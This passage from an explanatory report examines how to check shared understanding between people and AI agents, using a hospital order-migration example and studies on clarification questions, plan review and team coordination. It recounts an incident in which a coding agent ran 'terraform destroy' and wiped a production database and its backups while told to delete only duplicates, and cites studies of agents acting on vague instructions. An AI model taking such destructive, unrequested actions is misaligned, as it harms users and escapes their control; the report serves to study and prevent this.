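Repetition suits aviation because a radio frequency such as 125.46 means the same thing to the pilot and the controller. "Stale" can mean different things to the user and the agent, so the agent could repeat "clear the stale medication orders before Monday's migration" word for word and still delete the blood thinner order.

### Using one's own words

In teach-back, a patient explains in her own words what she will do at home, such as when she will take a new drug. The doctor or nurse listens for anything missing or wrong, explains it again and asks her again. In a 2003 study, Dean Schillinger and colleagues recorded doctors' visits with diabetes patients and found that doctors checked whether patients had understood or could recall something new in only 12 of 61 visits. Patients whose doctors checked tended to have better-controlled blood sugar. But nobody assigned doctors to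 check or not, so those who did may have been better doctors in other ways.

I-PASS, a format for hospital handoffs, has a similar check between doctors. In its last step, "synthesis by receiver", the incoming doctor summarises what they have heard and the outgoing doctor corrects any errors or omissions. The Chicago interns who wrongly believed they had conveyed the most important information might have discovered their mistake this way.

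Amy Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS in nine North American hospitals and published the results in 2014. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from medical care fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Handoffs took no longer. Unpreventable injuries hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from healthier patients or from recording fewer problems.

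However, the hospitals introduced the receiver's summary as part of I-PASS, which also gave doctors training, a new written handoff document and feedback from senior colleagues who observed them. No comparison group continued with the old handoffs, so the results don't show how much the summary contributed. They also don't show how many misunderstandings the summaries caught, because the researchers counted errors in patients' care.

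Putting an instruction into new words is some evidence that a person has understood it, but weaker evidence that a language model has, because a model can paraphrase almost anything. The restatement "I'll remove the outdated prescriptions ahead of Monday's switch" changes nearly every word of the pharmacist's instruction, but she learns nothing new from it. A useful restatement has to replace "stale" with something definite, such as a number of days.

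### Explaining the plan

Chief Executive's *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said*, by a retired US battalion commander, describes two checks he used before an operation in Iraq in 2007. The first, the confirmation brief, came straight after he gave the order. Each of his six subordinate commanders told him the operation's purpose, their own unit's task, what the other units would be doing and what success would look like. They did this around one map, so they could also see where their tasks conflicted.

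The backbrief came later, once the subordinates had made their own plans. Each subordinate took the commander through the operation from start to finish, including timings, risks and where they relied on other units. The commander listened for anything that didn't fit his intent or another unit's plan.

He is certain that the briefings helped, but he reports no measurements, and many other factors could have made the operation succeed or fail. The study of four US battalions is less encouraging. The company commanders had also briefed their plans back, but a backbrief covers what the planner expects to happen, and when surprises came, the commanders still often failed to match their superior's intent.

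A backbrief from the agent would have been enough for the pharmacist. It might have read, "I'll select every order that nobody has edited for 30 days, delete them all and send you the total." That sentence contains all three differences between her understanding of the task and the agent's. But the agent would have to offer the backbrief, and she would have to read it.

### Do agents notice that something is missing?

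An agent that recognises a gap in its instructions can ask about it instead of guessing. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with 2,208 instructions for routine computer maintenance, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They kept each task the same but varied how clearly the instruction named the action and its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The vaguer instructions used phrases like "the stale config", which could refer to several objects.

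When agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time if the instruction named a unique target, but 8.6% of the time with the vaguest targets. They acted about as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

Agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and the software that ran it. Codex-5.1-mini, for example, asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own software but in only 10.5% in another program. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's software made asking easier. They did not test the strongest models, which may ask more sensibly.

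What the user leaves out also matters. In *AM-Bench* (2026), removing the goal from an instruction lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Removing the constraints made agents more likely to break them. The pharmacist's instruction had a goal and a deadline, so the agent had no obvious reason to stop. She left out the constraint that the orders of patients still in the hospital were off limits.

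Training can make agents ask more questions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included clear instructions, it judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how well they judged whether to ask, so the rate of questions is a poor measure here, as it is when counting grounding acts.

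### Does asking improve the result?

Clarifying a task before starting can make a large difference to the result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000, and left important requirements out of the opening request. The agent could question a simulated client before it started work, but not afterwards. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks passed every test of the finished software.

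| Model | No questions | Questions first | All requirements given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 tasks when given the incomplete request, 49 after asking questions, and 75 when given the complete request, so asking questions closed 62% of the gap. The strongest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 tasks after asking questions.

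These conditions favored the agents. They were told to clarify the critical details, and their client was another AI that had all the requirements and would answer any number of questions. A second AI checked each answer before the agent saw it. The experiment shows how much good answers help an agent, but not that an agent would ask the pharmacist about ward patients or that she would reply on a Friday evening.

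### How carefully do people read plans?

Many agents can present a plan and wait for approval, which resembles a backbrief. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent based on GPT-3.5 as it did six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency. Three of its plans were good and three were flawed. When people said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result, 75% to 97% in each group were right about the good plans, but only 3% to 27% were right about the flawed ones.

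That score is a little harsh, because one of the flawed plans led to the right result 78% of the time when people left the agent alone. But another flawed plan combined two currency trades in one step, although the agent could do only one thing per step. That plan always failed when it wasn't edited, and no more than 20% of the people who couldn't edit it had any doubts. Letting people edit plans slightly improved this one but lowered the quality of the good plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

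People seem to take plans more seriously than requests to approve a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors users find. Anthropic tested single prompts directly by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replacing one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% stopped it. The share was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

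The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the pharmacist, but real users get tired of prompts too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adjusted how closely they watched agents according to how much they trusted them, how risky the task felt and how tired they were.

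Making people look for the assumptions behind a plan can help them find errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an agent's wrong results recognised them as wrong 39% to 65% of the time, depending on the display. Some were falsely reassured by steps that looked reasonable, but a list of the agent's assumptions helped some find the error.

A larger experiment makes this look less promising. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI-written plans, some with planted errors. People who had to name an assumption behind the plan accepted fewer flawed plans than people who had to imagine a step going differently, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no question. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks,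 the assumptions group gave accurate feedback less often than the group with no question. Ghosh and colleagues still recommend asking about assumptions, but their results don't show that it works better than asking nothing.

### An agent that destroyed the wrong database

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud on 26 February 2026. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records what it manages in a "state file". To save a few dollars a month, Grigorev had put the new site in the same Terraform setup as an online course platform, against the agent's advice.

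1. Grigorev had a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create them again.
2. He noticed a long list of new resources, asked the agent why there were so many and stopped it. By then, it had created some duplicates.
3. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. It reported that it had identified them and was deleting them.
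4. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file, which listed the whole course platform, replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent announced that it would switch to "terraform destroy", because deleting the resources with the program that had created them would be cleaner. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead.

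The command deleted the platform's database and the rest of its infrastructure, along with two and a half years of students' work. It also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database about 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) also traced the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the real system from what was safe to delete.

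Grigorev needed a list of the resources that the command was about to destroy, which would have included the course database. Terraform can produce this list without deleting anything. Earlier that evening, a list of resources had alerted him to the first mistake. A readback or a restatement in the agent's own words would not have helped, because "delete only the duplicates" was exactly what he wanted. He even got a short backbrief, with a method and a reason, and agreed with it. He has since stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and reviews every plan himself.

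### Misunderstood, mistaken or ignored

Grigorev's account doesn't establish that the agent misunderstood him. The agent started by deleting duplicates, as he had asked, and its reason for switching to Terraform makes sense only if it was still talking about duplicates. Perhaps it understood the instruction but was wrong about what the state file now contained. If so, he and the agent agreed with each other and were both mistaken. Or the agent may have lost track of the word "only" during a long session.

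Just before the command, someone could have asked a copy of the agent's session what the user wanted to keep and what the command would delete. The answers could have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

| The copy's answers | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Wrong about what he wants to keep | It misunderstood the instruction |
| Right about that, wrong about what the command will delete | It is mistaken about the situation |
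| Right about both | The working agent has lost or ignored the instruction |

The last row needs some care, because the first question may remind the copy of an instruction that the working agent is no longer using.

*SWE-Clar* used a similar method on a larger scale. After each agent had finished questioning the client, the researchers continued the conversation in two separate runs, one where the agent answered questions about the requirements and one where it built the software. The models answered wrongly on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. A restatement could catch these misunderstandings. For 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the agent answered correctly but built the wrong thing. These failures include both ordinary programming errors and forgotten instructions, which Li and colleagues don't separate. In either case, the agent could have restated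 the requirement perfectly and still built software that didn't meet it.

### The first twenty orders

The hospital can get around this by having the agent show what it is about to do to particular orders. Suppose that on Friday it sends the pharmacist the first twenty orders on its list, including these three:

| Order | Patient | Last edited | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinner | On a ward | 40 days ago | Delete |
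| Antibiotic | Went home 32 days ago | 35 days ago | Delete |
| Eye drops | Went home 5 months ago | 5 months ago | Delete |

She can see from the table how the agent has interpreted "stale". The first row shows that it has included a patient who is still in the hospital, and the second that its cutoff is much shorter than 90 days. The last column shows that the agent is going to delete orders she wants to archive.

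The agent should make the list by running the selection part of its actual command, not from memory. Orders for ward patients and the most recently edited orders should be at the top. If the oldest orders came first, all twenty might belong to people who went home years ago, and only the word "Delete" would look wrong. Putting the pharmacist's own instruction next to the list would also help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory study of 80 volunteers, who wrongly approved 55% of forbidden actions from a short description, but 24% to 33% when they could also see the exact action, the user's original restriction and what the agent had done so far.

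A list of planned deletions doesn't show what the agent wrongly left out. If the agent's cutoff had been 200 days instead of 30, the pharmacist might have seen only orders that really were stale, and the other stale orders would have moved to the new system unnoticed. Showing the pharmacist a few orders that the agent plans to keep, chosen from just under the cutoff, would expose that error.

Her approval on Friday also covers only what was true that day. The man who went home four months ago belongs on the list that evening, and she would be right to approve it. But on Saturday he is back in the emergency department, so the agent has to check the list against the current patient records again just before it acts, and ask her about anyone who has returned.

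## Inferring understanding from performance and actions

If every patient gets the right drugs on Monday, the pharmacist will probably conclude that the agent understood her. Researchers often reason the same way, using a performance proxy (a result of joint work, such as score, speed or errors) as a sign of shared understanding. This takes little extra effort, because most organisations already record their results. Measuring results is also reasonable, since people value shared understanding because they expect it to improve results.

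Success is the strongest evidence of shared understanding when partners can't succeed without a common goal. In an experiment in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), a person and an AI scored only if both reached the same target, either a red star or a green triangle, before time ran out. An AI that accounted for people's beliefs about its intentions scored higher with human partners than one that modelled only their behaviour. But two partners who each chose a target at random would still match half the time.

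Most jobs are less strict, and the result can be good or bad whether or not the partners agree:

| | Patients get their drugs | A patient misses a drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Same understanding** | The agent archives the right orders | The agent archives the right orders, but the new software loses some of the others |
| **Different understandings** | A doctor changed the blood thinner dose on Thursday, so the order is too recent for the agent to delete | The agent deletes the blood thinner order |

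In the bottom left cell, the patient is safe by luck. An easy task can also keep the patient safe, for example if every old order belongs to somebody who left years ago. So can one capable partner, such as a nurse who notices that the drug is missing and enters the order again. *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* (Hidalgo, Rebensky and colleagues, 2023) points out that any team should finish a task given unlimited time, so a deadline makes the score more informative. But a deadline doesn't rule out luck, and in the photograph game GPT-4.1 gained points in rounds where a player could just copy the partner's guesses.

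Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that the pharmacist and the agent share an understanding. Migrations like this go well 95% of the time when partners do and 80% of the time when they don't. After a success, the chance that they share an understanding is:

(0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80) = 0.73

A Monday without errors would raise the hospital's confidence only from 70% to 73%. A failure would be more informative, lowering it to 37%, but by then a patient may have missed his drug.

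### Comparing the pair with each partner alone

Researchers can also test whether a human and an AI do better together than either does alone, which they call synergy or complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Both reviews report Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, corrected for small samples.

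| Human and AI together, compared with | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Experiments with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than whichever partner was better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 means the average pair scored lower than about 64% of the better partner's solo results. This figure comes from only 171 of the newer review's 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. Results also varied widely between experiments.

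Neither a gain nor a loss shows whether the partners understood each other. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Compared with the better partner working alone, the human and AI together were four percentage points less accurate in the first task and nine points more accurate in the second. But there is no sign in either task that people misunderstood what the AI was trying to do. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the gain in the second task came partly from people's knowledge of birds.

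Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort decisions by whether the human's first judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision are right. If the final decision always follows the two partners when they agree, it follows from these definitions that the pair beats both of them only under two conditions:

- The human rightly overrules the AI more often than the human wrongly overrules it.
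- The AI rightly changes the human's mind more often than it wrongly changes it.

If people's first judgements in the bird task were as accurate as those of people working alone, the margins were 17 and 9 birds in every 100. Neither condition requires the partners to understand each other. In Campagner and colleagues' baseline setting, the partners judge each case without seeing each other's answers, and they can still gain from making different mistakes if whoever combines the answers can tell which one to trust. The pair can also lose without any misunderstanding. Campagner and colleagues conclude from seven clinical case studies that a much stronger AI can prevent synergy because people stop correcting it.

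People may also improve simply because they learn the task as they go. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to this learning.

An attempt to improve understanding may leave the task score unchanged. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) compared agents with and without the ability to reason about what their human partner was thinking. In one group, the average best score was 169.7 with this ability and 168.5 without it, not a significant difference. The ability may not have improved understanding, or the task may not have rewarded the improvement, and the score isn't enough to tell which.

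### Do the partners' actions depend on each other?

After the pharmacist goes home on Friday, nothing she does affects the agent's work. A good result would then show that the agent worked well alone, not that the two coordinated. Before crediting a team with coordination, researchers can therefore check for interdependence, that is, whether one partner's actions depend on the other's.

One measure is mutual information, the amount that knowing one partner's action reduces uncertainty about the other's:

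I = Σ p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here x is the pharmacist's action, y is the agent's, p(x, y) is how often the two occur together, and the sum covers every combination. Suppose she marks 1,000 orders, half "keep" and half "remove". If the agent always follows her marks, I is 1 bit. If it follows 90% of each kind, I is 0.53 bits, and if it ignores them, I is 0.

*Observing resilient performance in space-based teaming mission using digital technologies* reports two engineering tests in which average mutual information (AMI) was more sensitive to teammates' influence on each other than the number of messages was. That makes sense, because an agent can send many messages that nobody acts on.

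However, partners can depend on each other without agreeing. If the agent removed every order marked "keep" and kept every order marked "remove", the value of I would still be 1 bit. Two partners who react to the same alarm can also appear to depend on each other when they don't. A value near zero is therefore the most useful result, because it shows that the joint score can't be evidence of coordination.

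### Causing a problem and timing the recovery

Partners may work together smoothly for hours because nothing tests them. In a perturbation test, researchers deliberately cause a problem and measure whether and how quickly the team recovers.

The psychologist Nancy Cooke and her colleagues used such problems to study an AI "synthetic teammate" in a simulated drone crew. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three of their experiments. Nobody in the crew has all the information needed to take a good photograph. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and the photographer negotiate the height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. They communicate by text during 40-minute missions.

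| Experiment | Teams | Pilot | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | A participant, whom teammates in half the teams believed to be an AI | Teams that believed this planned less and handled targets less efficiently |
| Second | 30 | An AI, a participant or a trained researcher | Teams with the researcher did best |
| Third | 20 or 22 (published accounts differ) | A researcher imitating the AI | Over time, teams overcame more display failures but fewer failures by the pilot |

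In the first experiment, people who thought the pilot was an AI liked it more and reported a lower workload, even though their teams were less efficient. Only the second experiment used a real AI, a program built on ACT-R, a model of human thinking. Ambiguous messages could make the program malfunction, so its language skills were far below those of current models. Teams with the program matched ordinary human teams in overall performance and in the number of unexpected problems they overcame, but they photographed targets less efficiently.

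In the third experiment, researchers caused three kinds of problem. In the first, a display stopped showing information that a teammate could supply. In the second, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what a teammate needed. The third was a simulated cyberattack in the last mission, which made the pilot fly to a dangerous site while claiming to do something else. Teams handled the attack worst. It is also the problem most like the hospital's, because the pilot's messages did not reveal what it was doing.

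Demir, McNeese and colleagues, in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, used message times to measure how long teams took to work out a new way of doing the task and then to carry it out. Teams recovered better from display failures than from the pilot's failures. The researchers suggest that the pilot's odd behaviour was harder to recognise, and that people may have trusted the pilot too much.

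The hospital could run a similar test on a copy of its records. While the agent is working, a colleague readmits an invented patient and records what happens:

| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The patient returns to a ward, and the agent removes his orders | |
| 10:25 | A nurse asks where the orders are | 25 |
| 10:32 | The pharmacist and the agent agree on what to do | 7 |
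| 10:40 | The orders are back | 8 |

Most of the delay comes before anybody notices, so a faster way to restore orders would help less than an automatic alert about readmissions.

In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023) time a team's recovery without waiting for someone to mention a problem. They record 39 signals every second from a drone team's messages, controls and aircraft, and calculate how varied the signals are within a moving window of time. The variety rises when a failure forces the team to do things differently, and the researchers time how long it takes to increase, peak and settle. In two experiments, these times correlated consistently with how efficiently teams photographed targets, but less consistently with their overall mission scores.

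Grimm and colleagues also use a simpler recovery score, which is efficiency at the target after a failure minus efficiency at the target where the failure happened. A team that drops to 500 points and then returns to 900 gets 400, while a team that stays at 900 or at 300 gets 0. They acknowledge that a low score can mean either that the failure hardly affected the team or that the team performed poorly throughout.

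Quick recovery doesn't show that partners shared an understanding before the failure. Grimm and colleagues suggest that a resilient team can overcome an error caused by a lack of shared awareness by quickly changing how it coordinates. This is valuable when the error can be undone. But if the agent has permanently deleted the blood thinner order and the patient has missed two doses, good coordination on Monday can't undo the missed doses.

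### Is team understanding in people's heads or in what they do?

The drone researchers based their work on interactive team cognition, a theory that Cooke and others set out in 2013. According to the theory, a team's thinking takes place in the interaction between its members, so researchers should study how members communicate and coordinate rather than how closely their individual knowledge matches.

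Demir, McNeese and Cooke measured how repetitive each team's messages were. They recorded which members sent a message each minute, then calculated determinism, the share of recurring states that belong to longer repeated sequences. It is 0% if the pattern never repeats and 100% if it repeats perfectly. In their second experiment, an example team with a participant as pilot scored 34%, one with a trained researcher 47% and one with the AI 52%. They conclude that teams do best when their coordination is neither chaotic nor rigid. *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training* (David, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that, among all-human emergency medical teams, the best switched more often between orderly and disorderly coordination, though they also spent more time in the orderly kind.

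Determinism is hard to interpret by itself. In the example team with the AI, high values tended to occur when all three members were silent. The measure also does not account for message content, so "archive" and "delete" would count the same.

The best evidence for the interactive view is the trained pilot, a researcher who followed a script for asking teammates for information at the right time. This one change in how the team communicated was associated with better performance. Supporters of this view can also cite studies of human teams, in which overlap between mental models accounts for only about 11% of the variation in performance.

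A believer in shared mental models could reply that the researcher knew when to ask only because the script contained an excellent model of what each teammate needed. Demir, McNeese and Cooke themselves say that the AI knew its own needs but did not know its teammates' needs at the right time, which sounds like a gap in its knowledge of the team. Supporters of the opposing view could answer that such knowledge is useless until somebody acts on it, and that a few more messages on Friday would have exposed the pharmacist's misunderstanding, whatever each partner had in mind.

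Both sides are partly right, and the measure should depend on the work. A drone crew exchanges messages throughout a mission, and those messages provide plenty of evidence. The pharmacist and the agent provide almost none, so somebody has to find out what each of them means.

### Working out what partners believe from what they do

Actions can reveal what a partner believes before there is a result to score. *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (Seo, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for calculating from a surgical team's actions whether its members have different mental models.

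The main example is protamine, a drug that restores normal blood clotting after heart surgery. The team has to give it over five to ten minutes, because giving it all at once can cause a life-threatening reaction. A trainee anaesthetist may not know this, since the team gives heparin, the drug that protamine reverses, all at once. A sterile drape prevents the surgeon from seeing what the trainee does.

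The method uses Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each possible belief after every action:

New probability of a belief ∝ old probability × chance of the action if the partner holds that belief

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all possible beliefs have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the hospital applies this to the agent. Based on previous jobs, the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent will include every patient's orders and an 80% chance that it will include only those of discharged patients.

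| What the agent does | Chance of this if it means discharged patients | Chance of this if it means every patient | Updated probability that it means every patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the orders | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Reads when somebody last edited each order | 0.6 | 0.9 | 27% |
| Drafts a list without checking who has gone home | 0.1 | 0.8 | 75% |

Counting the orders provides no evidence, because the agent would do that either way. The second action raises the probability from 0.2 to (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27. The third action provides the strongest evidence and is still harmless.

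Seo and colleagues do this for each team member, pick each member's most likely belief, and report a mismatch if the beliefs differ. In the example, the method would report a mismatch only after the third action, when the probability passes 50%. The hospital might prefer to ask the pharmacist at 27%, because asking takes only a minute and a wrong deletion could kill a patient.

### How accurate is it?

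Seo and colleagues tested the method on 300 simulated operations, without any real people or AI partners. In 155 of them, the trainee wrongly intended to give all the protamine at once. When the surgeon asked for the drug, almost the only evidence available to the method was how often the trainee had spoken. This counted as evidence because Seo and colleagues had assumed that trainees who understood the task would communicate more.

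It identified 119 of the 155 mismatches, a recall of 76.8%. It was right in 66.3% of all operations, which implies about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations without a mismatch. Its precision was therefore about 65%, not much better than the 52% it would get by flagging every operation.

Precision would be far lower if mismatches were rare. If only 5% of operations had a mismatch and the method otherwise performed equally well, about 8% of its alarms would be correct. A surgical team would probably learn to ignore an alarm that went off in almost half of all normal operations, although Seo and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less when lives are at stake.

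Once the trainee had given the drug, the method was always right, because the dose showed what the trainee believed. In 31 operations, a fifth of all the mismatches, the trainee gave the drug wrongly but the patient had no reaction. Judging understanding by the patient's condition would have missed these mismatches.

In a second simulation, one nurse asks another to fetch either sutures or a scalpel. The method detects the request but not which item was requested, so it must infer what each nurse has in mind. It detected 75.9% of mismatches within five steps of the request, before the tool arrived, and 98.5% by the end.

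These results are probably close to the best case, because the method knew exactly how the simulated people behaved. To use it, somebody has to specify:

- the situations that can arise and the actions available in each
- the beliefs that each partner might hold, and how likely each one is at the start
- how likely each action is for a partner with each belief
- how actions change the situation

Drawing up the list of beliefs is the hardest part. If the hospital considers only whose orders the agent will include, the method can't reveal that the agent also means to delete those orders. The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same throughout the task.

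An AI partner makes one of these requirements easier to meet because the hospital can test copies of the agent, which isn't possible with a pharmacist. The hospital could tell some copies to include only discharged patients and others to include everyone, run each many times on test data, and count how often each group checks who has gone home. But copies given explicit instructions may behave differently from an agent that arrived at the same interpretation by itself.

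### A coach that interrupts

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, built a system that learns human behavior from examples and tested it with people. Forty participants first did two tasks on a computer with a robot partner and reported where they intended to go. The system learned from this data how people with different intentions move.

In the Movers task, a person and a robot carry three heavy boxes to a truck. They must lift each box together, but they can't communicate and each sees only part of the area. In the Flood task, they try to rescue seven people. Either partner can save three of these people alone, but the other four need both partners, so a pair that never coordinates could still save three.

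Socratic sees everything, infers what each partner intends and estimates the score they are heading for. It interrupts only if:

Best expected score − expected score with current intentions > cost of interrupting + safety margin

In Movers, the cost was 1 point and the margin was 5 points. If the partners were heading for 85 points but could get 95 by choosing the same box, the benefit would be 10, so Socratic would pause the task and recommend a box. If they could get only 90, it would not interrupt.

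In the main experiment, 30 people worked with the coach and 30 without it. Socratic interrupted an average of 3.9 times in Movers and 2.3 times in Flood.

| Task | Average score with Socratic | Average score without |
|---|---|---|
| Movers (150 minus the time taken and the cost of interruptions) | 90.8 | 78.6 |
| Flood (people rescued, out of seven) | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Both differences were statistically significant, but they don't show how well Socratic detects misunderstandings. Seo and colleagues don't report how many real mismatches it found or how many of its alarms were false. The comparison group had no coach, and Socratic had access to parts of the map that the participants couldn't see. A coach that recommended a good box at regular intervals, without inferring anybody's intentions, might also have raised the scores. Testing Socratic against such a coach would show how much the inference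 contributes.

### Does the warning come in time?

The final score comes too late to help the patient on the blood thinner. It can help with the next migration, but only if somebody finds out why this one failed. A running score may be no better, because "2,400 of 3,000 orders processed" looks like success to both partners.

A recovery test can take place days before the real job if the hospital has a safe copy of its records. The test will expose this misunderstanding only if the invented problem involves a patient on a ward. It also has to match the weekend's staffing. The pharmacist will be at home on Saturday, but if she is at her desk during the test, she might notice a missing order within minutes.

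Inferring understanding from actions can provide a warning during the job if a partner does something revealing before doing any harm. In Movers, a person carrying a box is almost certainly heading for the truck, while somebody with empty hands could be heading for any of the three boxes. With protamine, the most revealing action is the dangerous injection itself. A nurse walking towards the wrong cupboard gives more warning, because somebody can still call her back. Even so, one participant in the Socratic experiment complained that a suggestion came too late and wasted a few moves.

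An AI agent may delete the orders only seconds after drafting its list, before a message can reach the pharmacist at home, so the software would have to pause the agent automatically until she replied. If the agent would otherwise select and delete the orders with a single command, the hospital can create a revealing step by letting it list orders freely but requiring separate permission to delete them.

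## How the measures compare as early warnings

A warning helps the pharmacist only if somebody has enough time to respond before the harm occurs. The time between a measure's warning and the harm is its lead time. Suppose the agent starts deleting orders at 2 a.m. on Saturday. A warning from three decision questions at 4 p.m. on Friday would give her ten hours, while one from a monitor that infers the agent's intention from its draft list might give her 30 seconds.

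| Measure | Does it examine both partners? | Does it show where they differ? | Can it work before the agent acts? | Have researchers tested it with an AI partner? | How much does it interrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | Usually only the person | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Questions about the situation | It can | Yes, for facts | Yes, in a rehearsal | Yes, but mostly on the person's side | A lot, if the work has to stop |
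| Comparing concept networks | Yes | Only if somebody lists the links that differ | Yes | Rarely | A lot (45 ratings for ten concepts) |
| Decision questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in similar tests, not with both answering separately | A few minutes |
| Prediction tests | One predicts and the other acts | Yes, for the cases in the test | Yes, on a copy | Yes | A few minutes |
| Conversation analysis | Only what they write or say | Seldom | Yes, if they talk enough first | Yes | Not at all |
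| Restatement or list of planned actions | The agent states its reading and the person compares | Yes, if it is specific | Yes | Yes, but people missed many errors | A few minutes of reading |
| Performance | Only their joint result | No | Only in a rehearsal | Yes | Not at all |
| Inference from actions | Yes | Yes, if somebody thought of that difference beforehand | Only if revealing but harmless actions come first | Yes, with a robot in simple games | Only when it raises an alarm |

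The measures that don't interrupt anybody rely on what the partners produce anyway, which is very little in the hospital example.

Decision questions have the best row in the table apart from the evidence column. A list of planned actions has more evidence behind it, but much of that evidence shows people approving plans they should have rejected. Decision questions have the advantage of making the pharmacist commit to an answer before she sees the agent's, whereas a list shows her the agent's reading first, and she may find it reasonable.

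### Directness and timing

In *Team cognition in healthcare simulation*, Evans, Evans and Lingard (2025) sort measures of team understanding by how and when researchers collect the evidence. For direct measures, researchers ask team members privately what they know or expect, then calculate how well their answers match each other's or an expert's. Indirect measures use other evidence, such as how the team behaves or how well its members think they understood each other. All the examples come from human teams.

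| | Before the task | During the task | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Surgical staff sort 20 tasks by when they should happen and who should do them | Staff answer questions while the simulation is frozen | Staff say which drug the team should give next |
| **Indirect** | No example found | Observers record behaviour such as repeating back an instruction | Observers or staff rate how well the team worked |

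Most measures in healthcare simulation fall into the bottom right cell, the least useful one for an early warning. They are popular because they are easy to use, whereas a direct measure needs new questions for each kind of task, and experts have to help write them. Indirect measures can also mislead, because a team that says little may have a poor shared understanding or such a good one that it hardly needs to talk.

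The empty cell is less of a problem with an AI partner. People can't show how they will behave on a task before it starts, but the hospital can run a copy of the agent on test data and watch what it does, which gives an indirect measure before the task. For an agent, this may also be better evidence than a direct question, because its answers don't always match its actions. The hospital still has to ask the pharmacist directly, so the best comparison may be between her answer and the agent's behaviour.

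### Do the measures agree with one another?

In most studies that gave several measures of shared understanding to the same people, teams that scored high on one measure did not usually score high on the others. If two measures both captured shared understanding, high scores on one should usually come with high scores on the other.

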